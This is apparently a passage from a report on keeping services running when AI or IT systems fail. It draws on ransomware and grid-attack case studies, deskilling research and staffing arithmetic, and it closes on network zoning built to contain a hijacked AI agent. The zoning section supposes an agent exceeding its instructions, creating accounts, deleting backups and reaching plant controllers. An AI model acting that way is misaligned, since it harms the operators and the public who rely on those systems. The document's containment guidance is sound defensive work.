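Ransomware hit Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service, on May 14, 2021. The attack led to all of the HSE's IT systems being shut down nationwide, according to a briefing by the US health department (HHS). The Stack reports that the ransomware affected more than 80% of the HSE's IT, which included over 70,000 devices at 4,000 locations. The shutdown therefore also cut staff off from systems that the ransomware had not damaged.

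The losses included patient records, laboratory systems and payroll, according to HIPAA Journal. Staff switched to pen and paper, which kept much of the service going, but far from all of it. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services, including surgery and radiotherapy. Nurses can record a patient's temperature on paper, but a radiotherapy machine needs a detailed digital plan of where to aim and what dose to give.

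The attackers supplied a working key to unlock the files, according to *Healthcare cyber attacks* (2022), an article by the Canadian law firm BLG, but HHS still puts the time to full recovery at four months. After unlocking the files, staff have to make sure that each system is clean, reconnect it and enter what people wrote on paper during the outage.

The HSE has given the same figure for two different things. In a letter to a member of parliament, HSE (2024) gave €102,099,792 as the "total cyber cost to date", including legal costs. In a letter to another member, HSE (2025) gave it as investment in cybersecurity since the attack. Overtime and cancelled clinics are losses caused by the attack, but a new security system is not. RTÉ's *HSE must spend €657m to bolster cyber security* reports a larger figure from Ireland's state auditor, but that is planned spending on improvements over seven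 years. The auditor found in 2022 that nobody had yet determined the full cost or the long-term effect on patients.

The differences between hospitals could be more informative than the national totals, because all of them faced the same attack at the same time. According to the HSE's 2024 letter, the impact depended on the type of care, how much a service relied on software for patient data, the existing IT and the local IT support. The letter includes no measurements, so we can't tell which of these mattered most, or why 31 acute hospitals had cancellations and the other 23 did not.

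### Polish energy sites, 2025

On December 29, 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants in Poland. The weather was cold and snowy, so a long heating outage could have been dangerous.

The companies that run the local grids lost contact with the wind and solar farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, the grid would have remained stable even if all the farms had stopped. A Dragos executive told SecurityWeek that engineers had developed a way to repair some of the damaged controllers but could not restore others on site.

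The larger heat and power plant supplied nearly half a million customers. The attackers tried to destroy its data, but security software detected and blocked the attempt, so the plant never had to work without its computers.

The smaller plant, which supplied heat to about 50,000 residents, did need a fallback. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that intruders stopped several controllers and set passwords to lock the staff out. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down around 7 a.m. About half an hour later, operators began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. They brought the plant back after a short outage, and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska doesn't give the outage's exact duration or its cost.

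The operators did this without knowing they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. The intruders remained in the network until about 10:10 a.m., well after the repairs had begun, and could perhaps have stopped the controllers again. The quick recovery may therefore have depended partly on luck.

Reloading also erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months. Operators who restart a faulty AI system face the same choice between recovering quickly and keeping the evidence. Copying the logs to another machine while the system runs would avoid much of the problem.

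The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a minister who said the attacks disclosed in January had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That sounds more alarming than CERT Polska's finding about the grid, but the number suggests the minister meant the larger heat and power plant. What happened there is evidence for good intrusion detection, but it is little evidence of how institutions work without computers.

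### Deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals

The best evidence that a failed fallback can kill people comes from American hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of six years of ransomware attacks on hospitals to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They measured how many patients the hospitals treated and how many died there.

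Hospitals that suffer an attack may differ from other hospitals in ways that also affect deaths. For example, a hospital short of money might have both weak computer security and too few nurses. Neprash and colleagues therefore compared each attacked hospital with hospitals that would suffer an attack at least five weeks later. They used the week before the attack as the starting point, and estimated the effect as

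(change at the attacked hospitals) − (change at the comparison hospitals).

Suppose weekly admissions fall from 100 to 78 at the attacked hospitals and from 100 to 98 at the others. The estimated effect of the attack is a fall of 20 admissions a week, because the attacked hospitals would probably have lost the other 2 anyway. This assumes both groups would have followed the same trend without the attack.

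The number of patients fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%. If 3 in 100 such patients would normally die there, about 4 in 100 would die during an attack.

A hospital under attack may send ambulances elsewhere and cancel routine operations, so its new patients could be more or less ill than usual, which would change the death rate even if care stayed the same. Restricting the comparison to patients already in hospital avoids this problem, because they were admitted before the hospital knew its computers would fail.

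The estimate has risen as the research has developed. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that deaths in hospital rose by 20% to 35%. The higher estimate of 34% to 38% comes from the published abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). That narrow range seems to reflect different versions of the calculation. The margin of error is probably much wider, because few patients die in any one hospital in a week. Older patients may also be more vulnerable to delays than younger ones, whom Medicare mostly leaves out.

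The study doesn't separate the possible causes, such as missing records, slow laboratory results or overworked staff. If only an AI tool failed, staff would lose far less information, so the effect on deaths should normally be smaller. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI tool that keeps running but gives doctors wrong advice.

Patients whom one hospital can't treat often go to another. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) examined two San Diego emergency departments that had not been attacked but were near a hospital group that was attacked in May 2021. It compared the four weeks of the attack and recovery with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

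Together, the departments received an average of 218 patients a day before the attack and 251 during it. The median time in the waiting room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of people who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, presumably because ambulances brought patients who would otherwise have gone to the hospitals under attack.

Some of the increase probably had other causes. The departments still received 239 patients a day in the four weeks after the attack, when the pandemic was easing and people were returning to hospitals. Daily visits during the attack were 5% higher than in that period, and 15% higher than in the weeks before the attack. The study also covers one city and has no comparison group. It still gives hospitals a good reason to plan together, since one hospital's fallback may be to send its patients to another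 that relies on the same supplier.

### Why some fallbacks worked better

The table sets out the four cases, with the Polish sites that lost systems on separate rows.

| Case | What failed | What replaced it | How much service survived | Recovery | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Control-room computers and links to substations | Crews closing breakers by hand | About 225,000 customers lost power | 3 to 6 hours for power, months for normal control | No reliable figure |
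| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Office and production IT | Manual operation and paper | Smelters kept running; extrusion fell to about half | Weeks for production, longer for administration | 550 to 650 million kroner in half a year |
| Ireland, 2021 | Health service IT nationwide | Pen and paper | 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services | 4 months | About €102 million, described inconsistently |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote monitoring and control | Nothing immediate; the sites ran without it | All generation | Some devices beyond repair on site | Not reported |
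| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Controllers for a turbine and water treatment | Controller programs reloaded from backups | All customers kept heat and power | A short outage | Not reported |

Manual equipment clearly helped in Ukraine, where the breakers still worked by hand, and at Norsk Hydro's smelters. It wasn't essential at the smaller Polish plant, which recovered by repairing its digital controls, or at the wind and solar farms, which carried on without any action by their staff. Ireland's hospitals had plenty of equipment that people could use by hand, such as thermometers and scalpels, but still had to cancel operations.

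The effect of experience is harder to judge. Ukrainian crews knew their substations, and some of Norsk Hydro's retired workers knew methods that younger ones had never used. Irish doctors and nurses were also experienced, but they still couldn't know what another hospital had found in a patient's blood test. Experience seems to have been necessary for most of these fallbacks, but it doesn't explain why some worked so much better than others.

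Access to information fits the cases better. The jobs that continued most easily, such as closing a breaker or making standard metal, needed little new information. The operators at the Polish plant had the information they needed in their backups. Norsk Hydro's Building Systems unit and the Irish hospitals depended on details that changed with every customer or patient, and they fared worst. None of the published accounts measures how much a printed order list or patient summary would have helped, so the evidence that printed information in particular helps is indirect.

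Long disruptions are particularly harmful where work piles up. In Irish hospitals, each additional day without computers brought more patients, more paper and more postponed appointments. Ukraine's power companies worked manually for months, but their customers were without power only for hours. Once the breakers were closed, the main burden fell on the staff. A long disruption can also result from a weak fallback or poor backups, so simply comparing long and short disruptions would mix up cause and effect.

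This suggests that institutions should worry most about losing AI that gathers or interprets information that changes from case to case. Fixed rules can often replace an AI program that adjusts a pump. But if a hospital brings together a patient's notes, scans and test results only in an AI tool, staff could lose much the same information that Irish staff lost when that tool fails, even though the original records still exist.

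This pattern rests on a handful of cases that also differ in size, country, attacker and date, and any of those differences could explain part of it. The same drop in output would also be much more serious at a hospital, which could not accept lost patients the way Norsk Hydro could accept lost sales.

These cases aren't a random sample. Large disruptions lead to public inquiries and impressive recoveries make good stories, so both are easier to find than cases where staff coped imperfectly for a week. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that researchers found 374 ransomware attacks on American health care organisations between 2016 and 2021, of which 166, or 44%, disrupted care. Most of the other 208 attracted little attention, perhaps because the fallback worked, the attackers reached nothing important or nobody recorded the disruption.

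The smaller Polish plant nearly went unrecorded as well. Its owner reported the shutdown only for information, believing a contractor had caused it. CERT Polska looked more closely because attackers had struck other energy sites the same day.

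## How do staff keep the ability to work without AI?

Fallbacks that rely on people work only if they can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice they need. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but operators who mostly watch gradually lose the ability to take over.

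According to Bainbridge, a practised operator in a process plant moves the process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't easily tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary operation.

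Finding a fault takes knowledge of how the process works. Bainbridge argued that people build this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they forget most of what they learn in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises. Many operators in the early 1980s had run their plants by hand before automation arrived, so they could draw on experience that their successors would lack. An operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn this, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that.

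The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators and pilots, but the prediction about later generations of operators was a concern rather than a finding.

### Pilots without their flight computers

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied which systems they could use.

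The pilots' hand-flying held up well. In one part of the test, they flew towards the airport without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. They strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses and missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 0 courses and 4 speeds when the autopilot was on. Yet only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised flying this way at least sometimes.

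The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each step of the route. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing, three descended below the minimum height, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

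The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and gave the pilots faulty instruments. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but only 11 visibly checked another one, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed together, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off.

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who normally flew without automation, so they couldn't show that automation caused the errors. But their results match a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and tracking their position.

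The simulator sessions lasted about five hours in total, so they are mainly evidence about the start of an outage. Over several weeks of daily manual work, staff would presumably recover much of the skill they had lost. The first few shifts of a long AI outage may therefore be the most dangerous, because staff may be able to handle the equipment but lose track of what should happen next.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

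The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens people's skills comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others.

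Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more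 of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without AI before it was introduced. If the AI helped and only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. A change in patients or workload could explain why later rates were low both with and without AI, but the doctors may also have become less attentive in both cases.

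*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism and calls the study a contested first signal. One objection is that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A newer Norwegian trial is closer to an AI outage because it took the AI away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

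| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days when the AI was off |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI had gone |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI had gone |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. They suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone, which would help in a long outage. But the AI had not measurably helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval is a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. And some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies after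 the AI was gone, one of them only 14.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is also reassuring. One hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and adenoma detection in the other rooms didn't decline. Doctors may have improved with experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after using AI.

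None of these studies tested doctors who had used AI for many years or who had never learned to work without it. A colonoscopy without AI still has a working camera and a trained doctor, but some AI outages would take away much more.

### People who learn with AI

New staff may be at greater risk than experienced ones, because they could fail to learn a skill at all. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 168 people answered reading comprehension questions. Half of them had AI help at first. On the last three questions, which everyone answered without help, this group solved 76%, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone throughout. The group that started with AI also skipped more questions.

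How people use AI seems to affect how well they later work without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards than those who had practised without it, but an AI tutor designed to support students' own reasoning largely avoided this harm. A hospital could apply this by having trainees commit to an answer before the AI shows its own.

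People also seem to be poor judges of what they can do alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that participants who had played a board game with AI help did not reliably play better once the help ended, but rated their success more highly than those who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that forecasts based on people's results with AI overestimated how well they would solve logic puzzles without it. Managers therefore can't rely on staff confidence or good results with AI, and have to test people without it.

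These experiments used short exercises rather than professional work, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a control room or a hospital ward.

### Skill, knowledge and numbers

An institution that has used AI for years can lose its staff's skill, their knowledge of how the process works, or the staff themselves. A day of work without AI can help show which it has lost. Staff who know what to do but are slow and clumsy have lost skill. Staff who follow the procedure but can't say why a reading looks wrong lack knowledge of the process. If staff do everything correctly but finish less than half the work, there are too few of them.

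Staff can usually regain lost skills through practice, but training can't make up for missing staff. Knowledge is also harder to replace than skill once the people who had it have left, which is why the retired workers at Norsk Hydro were so useful.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,200 applications a day (all figures here are invented). Before AI, it needed 60 caseworkers on duty, each handling 20 a day. With AI each can handle 50, so the office cuts the number on duty to 24. If the AI stops and the caseworkers are out of practice, they might handle 15 each, or 360 in total. Retraining brings them back to 20 each, or 480 in total, which is only 40% of the applications. To handle all 1,200 without AI, each caseworker would have to work two and a half times as fast as people did before AI.

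If AI makes each worker *k* times as productive and the employer cuts staff to match, the remaining staff can deliver only 1/*k* of the normal service without it. That is 40% when *k* is 2.5 and 10% when *k* is 10. The human fallback therefore weakens as AI improves, even if staff keep all their skills.

The office needs to keep 30 of its 60 caseworkers if 600 applications a day are urgent and it has set those as its minimum service. A team of 24 could reach 600 by working ten-hour days instead of eight, but probably not for three months. Keeping 30 would cost six more salaries than keeping 24, and the office could still cut half of the original posts. Instead of keeping the extra six, it could train six people from another department, provided the same outage wouldn't keep them busy with their own work.

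Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people. A week has 168 hours, and someone on a 40-hour contract who spends 15% of it on leave, sickness and training is available for 34. A water utility that had to keep a person at each of 40 pumping stations day and night would need about 200 people.

Official advice focuses on staff skills. CISA and its partners warn in their guidance on AI in operational technology that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, written with three other US agencies, urges operators to practise manual operation and routinely test their standby arrangements, but does not explain how to work out how many people this takes.

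### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The benefits office could similarly have its caseworkers take turns working a day without AI. With the AI working, its 30 caseworkers can handle 1,500 applications a day, but the office receives only 1,200. Each person who works without AI handles 30 fewer applications that day, so ten people could do so every day without creating a backlog, and everyone would get a turn every third day. The six extra caseworkers who provide the fallback would also free up the time for this practice.

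It isn't clear how much practice without AI is enough. In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, but detection in those procedures fell. Either regular unaided work didn't protect the doctors' skill, or the fall had another cause. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall.

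Practice has to include the decisions that the AI normally makes. Of the 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they moved the controls themselves but followed a computer's steering guidance. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to maintain pilots' skill at reading their instruments. A nurse who measures a patient's pulse but lets an AI tool decide who needs a doctor is in a similar position. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that people who put more independent effort into the puzzles while AI was available gained more skill.

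Simulators let people practise without risk to the service. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people need a realistic and expensive one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers should also teach general ways of finding faults. The study of pilots gives some support for this. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better in the test than the others, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

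Old cases give staff an inexpensive way to practice working without AI. A bank could give its fraud team last year's payments with the AI's scores removed, then compare the team's decisions with which payments turned out to be fraudulent. The team would get the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential, and no customer would be affected.

An unannounced drill tests whoever is on duty. If managers know the date, they can put their best people on that shift and print the forms the day before. Apparently no trials have compared announced and unannounced drills for the loss of AI, so the case for surprise rests mostly on common sense. A hospital could reduce the risk to patients by hiding the AI's output from staff while a supervisor watches it and stops the drill if a patient might come to harm. An hour is enough to learn whether staff know where the forms are, but it takes several shifts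 to learn whether there are enough staff. These drills can be run separately from technical tests of disconnecting the systems.

Specialists who can work without AI are a useful reserve, especially for their knowledge of the process. An institution might keep a few on staff or pay recent retirees to be on call. But they forget too. The 1971 pilots lost some of their ability to follow procedures after four months, so a retired engineer who hasn't seen the plant for three years may not be much help in the first hours of an outage. Regular shifts would keep these specialists up to date and let them teach younger colleagues while the equipment is running.

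### Sector exercises

Some problems appear only when many institutions practise together. The largest such exercise for the North American power grid is GridEx, which the E-ISAC holds every two years. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII on November 18 and 19, 2025, up 48% from 2023. SecurityWeek reports that participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose 70%, which is welcome because they are likely to have fewer spare staff.

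The scenario involved cyber and physical threats and was designed to test emergency and recovery plans. These figures count the organisations that practised but don't measure whether their staff became better at manual work. In March 2026, the organisers published a report on lessons learned, with recommendations for the industry and government.

An exercise on the same scale could simulate the loss of a widely used AI model. Each participant would have to say how many extra people it needed and where it would find them. If 50 utilities planned to call the same 30 contractors, they would find out before a real outage. Participants would be working through plans and phone calls, so staff would still need separate practice doing the work without AI.

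### The cost of working without a better AI

Practising without AI can harm people today. *Colorectal Cancer*, a medical review, cites a 2025 analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the miss rate by 55%. A patient whose doctor is practising without AI could reasonably object to a higher risk of a missed adenoma, since the outage the doctor is preparing for may never come.

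Suppose a clinic does 5,000 colonoscopies a year, and its doctors find adenomas in 25% of patients without AI and 30% with it. If they do one in ten colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice, they will miss adenomas in about 25 patients a year that they would have found with it. Suppose also that the AI is out for 90 days once a decade, and that this practice keeps unaided detection at 25% during the outage instead of letting it slip to 20%. The practice then prevents missed adenomas in about 62 patients per outage, or about six a year on average, which is roughly a quarter of the number it causes.

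The clinic could reduce the harm by practising less. Doing one colonoscopy in 50 without AI would mean about five patients a year with missed adenomas, slightly fewer than the practice helps, but nobody knows whether that little practice would preserve the doctors' skill. The clinic could also give the practice to the staff who benefit least from AI. The experienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study found about as many polyps without AI, so their unaided work may have done patients little harm. But the staff who benefit most from AI probably also need the practice most.

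Staff can often practise working without AI while patients still benefit from it. For example, a radiologist can read a scan alone and then check the AI's reading before sending the report, though this takes more time. This is harder in a colonoscopy because the AI has to mark a growth while the camera is passing it, but a second person could watch the AI's screen and alert the doctor before they move on.

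Some institutions can reasonably let their staff lose a skill. Winneke's local rules can run the pumps without the AI, so its operators don't need to match the AI's energy savings by hand, though someone still has to understand the pumps in case the rules fail too. Many colonoscopies can also wait a few weeks if the AI is down. But an ambulance dispatcher who has never chosen a vehicle without AI might be unable to send one in time for an emergency. Regular practice without AI is much easier to justify for dispatchers, even if it slightly slows some responses on an ordinary day.

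## How should a network be divided to contain a failing AI system?

Staff can do only a limited amount of work by hand, so a fallback is easier to run when a failing AI system causes few other systems to fail. Dividing the network reduces the number of other systems each system can harm, which makes a cascade of failures less likely to grow.

Most official advice on dividing networks concerns intruders in industrial plants and rests more on expert judgement than on measurement. It applies fairly well to an AI agent that an attacker has hijacked or that exceeds its instructions, because in both cases a machine with legitimate access starts sending things it shouldn't. It is much less useful against an AI that makes mistakes while working as instructed.

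### Zones and conduits

The usual starting point is IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that designers using this model group equipment with similar security needs into zones and define controlled paths, called conduits, between them. A useful definition of a conduit specifies which system may open the connection, which system it may contact and what kinds of message may pass.

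NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) suggests several ways to group equipment, including by who manages it, how much the institution trusts it and how critical its function is. These criteria can conflict for an AI system. Suppose a utility's office data team maintains a model that schedules the pumps. Grouping by management puts the model on the office network, which then needs a connection to the pumps, while grouping by function puts it on the plant network, which the data team then needs to reach. It usually makes more sense to give the model its own small zone, with one tightly restricted connection to the office and another to the plant.

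For plants that follow the Purdue model, NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels. An office computer at level 4 should never connect directly to a controller at level 1, so a language model in the office has to get its pump readings from a system in between. NIST also suggests making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic. A hijacked machine may use outgoing traffic to fetch instructions or send out stolen data, but operators often neglect this traffic because it seems harmless.

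### What each barrier can stop

The table ranks the common barriers from weakest to strongest.

| Barrier | What it can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual LAN | Accidental traffic between groups of machines | An intruder who changes the settings of the shared switch |
| Firewall that checks addresses | Connections that nobody approved | Any message on an approved connection |
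| Firewall that reads messages | Forbidden commands on an approved connection | Plausible commands of a permitted kind |
| Intermediate network | Direct connections between office and plant | An intruder who takes over a system in the middle and moves on |
| Data diode | All network traffic in the blocked direction | Everything in the permitted direction |

A virtual LAN (VLAN) exists only in the settings of network switches. The switch labels each message with a number and delivers it only to ports assigned that number, so office and plant traffic can share equipment without mixing, but one wrong setting can join them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call such controls "minimally effective" and accept them only as an interim measure. While VLANs are in use, staff should be able to change switch settings only from the most trusted zone.

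A basic firewall, or an access list on a router, checks each message's source, destination and type against a list of what may pass. NCSC considers this the minimum between zones. More capable firewalls also inspect a message's contents, so they can let an AI system read a pump's speed but block a command to change it. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, which makes the firewall a valuable target for attackers.

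An intermediate network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), holds systems that both sides may use. A common example is a copy of the plant's historian, the database of past process readings. The plant sends new readings to the copy, and office systems query the copy without contacting the plant.

A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, typically with a light transmitter on one side, a receiver on the other and no return path. No software setting can reverse it. NIST gives the example of a one-way gateway between levels 2 and 3, which may protect everything at level 2 and below from an attack higher up. But many programs wait for a reply before they send more data, and a diode blocks the reply, so each side needs software that works without replies. Since the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, it may also have to number its messages and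 send each one several times.

Two diodes pointing in opposite directions would let an outside AI control a plant, but together they restore a two-way connection. NCSC advises against this design when ordinary software on the plant side has to process the untrusted messages, because a malicious message could exploit a flaw in that software. If data must go both ways, NCSC suggests a cross-domain solution, a set of controls built for one specific data flow, in which hardware checks the structure of incoming messages before any software handles them.

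### Grouping, mapping and separating

Under the July 2026 guidance for CI Fortify, an operator first identifies its vital systems and critical customers. It then groups its networks and machines by criticality and trust (step 3), maps every connection to the vital systems (step 4) and builds points where staff can cut those connections (step 5).

An AI program that sets a pump may be as critical as the pump's controller. But if the program also downloads weather forecasts from the internet, it is far more exposed than the controller and should be in a separate zone.

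The map in step 4 covers links to the office, the internet, cloud services and neighbouring utilities, as well as suppliers' remote access, including emergency-only access. For each link, the operator records who owns the systems at both ends, what kind of information it carries, how long it can be down and how much data the operator can tolerate losing. The map is a good way to find forgotten AI, because a sensor with built-in AI that contacts its manufacturer shows up as an internet connection even if nobody listed it as an AI system. Diagrams alone aren't enough, because NCSC warns that they may omit an unsecured radio link inside a plant.

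For step 5, the agencies ultimately want vital systems physically separated from other networks. Utilities with scattered sites can reserve a pair of optical fibres, or one wavelength of light within a fibre, for vital traffic. Utilities that must rent a phone company's network should treat it as hostile and encrypt their traffic with a dedicated device instead of relying on encryption built into the plant's equipment. Separation takes time and money, and the agencies consider each move towards it an improvement.

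The guidance also warns about services that the plant and the office share behind the scenes, since these can undo careful work on firewalls:

- **Identity.** If one login system serves both networks, an AI agent or intruder with administrator rights in the office may be able to create a valid account for the plant.
- **Naming.** Computers look up each other's addresses in a directory. If the office runs the only one, its failure can leave plant machines unable to find each other, and an intruder who controls it can send them to the wrong machine.
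- **Time.** When clocks drift apart, some login systems reject valid users, and investigators can't put events in order.
- **Storage.** An agent stuck in a loop could fill a shared disk with logs until the plant's historian has no room to write.
- **Backup.** An agent that can manage backups can also delete the copies that staff would need to repair its damage.

Software that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine creates a similar problem, because a busy AI program can slow down a control program on the same hardware. The agencies recommend building these services separately inside the plant. They also say less critical networks shouldn't be able to control the plant's backup power.

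### Ten assets and a hijacked agent

In this invented example, an attacker takes over a water utility's AI agent, which reads pump data and writes maintenance orders. The utility has ten other assets. The attacker can "reach" an asset if they can send it network traffic, which is often far from enough to control it.

In the flat network, any machine can contact any other. The zoned network has five zones. The agent has a zone to itself and may contact only the maintenance planner and a copy of the historian. The plant historian opens the connection that updates this copy and also collects readings from the server behind the operators' screens. No other traffic may pass between zones, but machines in the same zone can contact each other freely. The last design is the same as the zoned network, except that a data diode carries the historian's updates out of the plant.

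The table shows how many other systems the attacker would have to take over before reaching each asset.

| Asset | Zone | Flat network | Zoned network | Zoned, with one-way link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance planner | Office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Historian copy | Intermediate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email server | Office | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Billing database | Office | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plant historian | Site operations | 0 | 1 | Out of reach |
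| Laboratory database | Site operations | 0 | 2 | Out of reach |
| Operator-screen server | Control | 0 | 2 | Out of reach |
| Engineering workstation | Control | 0 | 3 | Out of reach |
| Pump controller | Control | 0 | 3 | Out of reach |
| Chlorine-dosing controller | Control | 0 | 3 | Out of reach |

The agent can immediately reach all ten assets in the flat network, but only two in either of the others. A determined attacker could still reach everything in the zoned network. The route to the pumps runs through the historian copy, the plant historian and the operator-screen server. The firewall stops the copy from opening a connection to the plant, but the plant historian has to process the copy's replies, and a malicious reply could exploit a flaw in the historian's software. The diode blocks these replies, which limits the attacker to four assets.

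If each of the three takeovers on the route to the pumps has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, the attacker reaches the pump controller 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If the plant historian and the operator-screen server have the same administrator password, an attacker who takes over the historian also gets the server, and the chance rises to 4%. A login system shared by the office and the plant could be worse, because it would probably need a two-way connection that bypassed the diode. The last column of the table would then no longer be true.

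Zones also make the network easier to monitor. In the flat network, all 55 pairs of the eleven machines, counting the agent, can communicate. The zoned network allows 14 of those pairs, only four of which cross a zone boundary, so an unexpected connection stands out.

### AI that gives advice

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners recommend that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the plant's systems. The maintenance agent with the one-way link follows this pattern. The agencies suggest sending only the summaries or measurements that the AI needs, through a staging area where staff can audit what leaves. Network diagrams and control logic should stay inside if possible, because they would help an attacker plan a more damaging attack. The data flow can also overload the network. In the agencies' fictional example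 of an AI that predicts generator failures, the data may use no more than 80% of the network's capacity.

This works for advice because a person carries the answer back. If the AI predicts that a pump bearing will fail within a month, an engineer can read the warning in the office, inspect the bearing and order a new one. An hour's delay hardly matters, and the pump keeps running if the AI goes down.

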